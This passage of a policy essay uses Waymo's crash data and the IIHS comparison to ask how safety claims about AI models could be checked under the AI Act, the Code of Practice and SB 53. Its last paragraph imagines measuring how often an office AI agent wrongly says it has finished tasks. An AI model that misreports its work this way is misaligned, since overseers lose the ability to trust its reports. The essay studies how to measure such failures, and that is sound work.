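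Each time Waymo expands to a new city, that is a kind of release, and its earlier results serve as a prediction of how its cars will perform there. Crash data can show whether that prediction was right. Waymo's figures aren't strictly pre-release claims, though, because the company published all of them after its cars had begun carrying passengers.

### Criticisms of the benchmark

IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes involving human drivers, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported. Companies running driverless cars report far more consistently, so comparing reported crashes directly would make their cars look worse than they are. Waymo therefore corrects its human benchmark by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This raises the human rate to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and the rate for Waymo's cars, 0.67, is 82% lower. Without the correction,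 the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

Some critics object that Waymo compares new cars with expensive sensors to an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. According to Infobae, they think the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. The insurance study tested part of this objection by also comparing Waymo with newer cars that had modern driver assistance. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of the other cars explains very little of the difference.

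The choice of place matters more. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different outcomes and periods, and Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. That adjustment is reasonable, since some streets are more dangerous than others, but it adds another choice that can affect the result.

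The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two further limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study period, so the results don't cover freeway driving. The cars also often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are present to get hurt. But empty cars can't explain the reduction in police-reportable crashes, most of which qualify without an injury, and they don't easily explain Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment.

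The most serious criticism is that crash statistics leave out other failures. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) notes that they don't include cars that block ambulances or illegally pass school buses. In July, NHTSA urged developers to stop their vehicles from blocking ambulances and called a vehicle that can't safely interact with first responders a danger to the public, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Even if Waymo is right that its cars crash less than people do, that doesn't show that they handle emergencies safely. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that companies' safety dashboards can work as public relations that plays down such failures.

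Even the crash comparison may be hard to repeat. Teoh and colleagues say their method is unsustainable as fleets grow, because someone has to read every crash description. IIHS wants a national system that collects both crash and mileage data in a standard form.

### What made the test possible

The Waymo comparison needed known exposure, an agreed outcome, a comparison group and public data. The table shows which of these the US reporting systems and the newer AI laws require.

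| Requirement | FDA database | Standing General Order | AI Act, high-risk systems | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exposure | No | No. Waymo volunteered its mileage | No | No | No |
| Agreed outcome | Partly. Companies often misclassify events | Yes | Partly. The Act defines serious incidents, but providers choose their accuracy metrics | Partly. The Code covers serious incidents, but sets no standard way to count safeguard failures | Partly. The law defines four kinds of incident |
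| Comparison group | No | No, but police already record human drivers' crashes | No, though a provider can compare results with its declared accuracy | Only for models judged "similarly safe or safer", which signatories compare with an earlier model | No |
| Public data | Yes | Yes, with three possible exceptions | No | No | Only transparency reports and a yearly summary of incidents. The incident reports are confidential |

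None of the five requires companies to disclose exposure, although it would usually be the easiest of the four to provide. A company that runs its own product already knows roughly how many miles its cars have driven or how many tasks its agent has attempted.

Voluntary mileage disclosure is much better at confirming true safety claims than at exposing false ones. Waymo has a good safety record, so publishing its mileage helps it win over passengers and city officials. A company whose cars crashed more often than human drivers would have a strong reason to withhold its mileage, and NHTSA's public data wouldn't reveal the higher crash rate.

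IIHS could check Waymo's conclusion without asking the company for its crash records because the data were public. An outside researcher couldn't do the same under the AI Act or the Code, even if a developer published its total usage, because the researcher still wouldn't have the incident reports.

### Where the analogy with general-purpose models breaks down

Miles driven are a fairly natural measure of exposure for vehicles, although the risk per mile varies by city. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The risk varies far more between conversations with a language model. One person may want a recipe while another wants help breaking into a bank, so a claim about safeguards needs a count of dangerous requests rather than of all conversations.

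Crashes are also easier to detect than most misuse of language models, because they damage cars and often involve another driver who wants compensation. Few road users try to make a driverless car crash, whereas attackers look for weak points in a language model's safeguards.

Claims about misuse also have no obvious human benchmark. Waymo's cars can be compared with human drivers, who do the same job on the same streets and whose crashes police have recorded for decades. A developer could compare its model with an earlier one, or with people who have only a search engine, but no authority keeps records for either comparison. Even a very large amount of use may not produce enough incidents to test claims about catastrophes. Waymo's cars had only about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles.

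Waymo can monitor its whole fleet because it operates every car itself. The developer of an open-weight model is more like the maker of a Level 2 car with limited data recording, so a low incident count might only mean that the developer saw few of the incidents that occurred.

The method would work best for AI agents that do ordinary work, such as the office agent, because their tasks are easy to count and often easy to check. An employer could create a human benchmark by giving some of the same tasks to office staff and counting how often they wrongly said they had finished.
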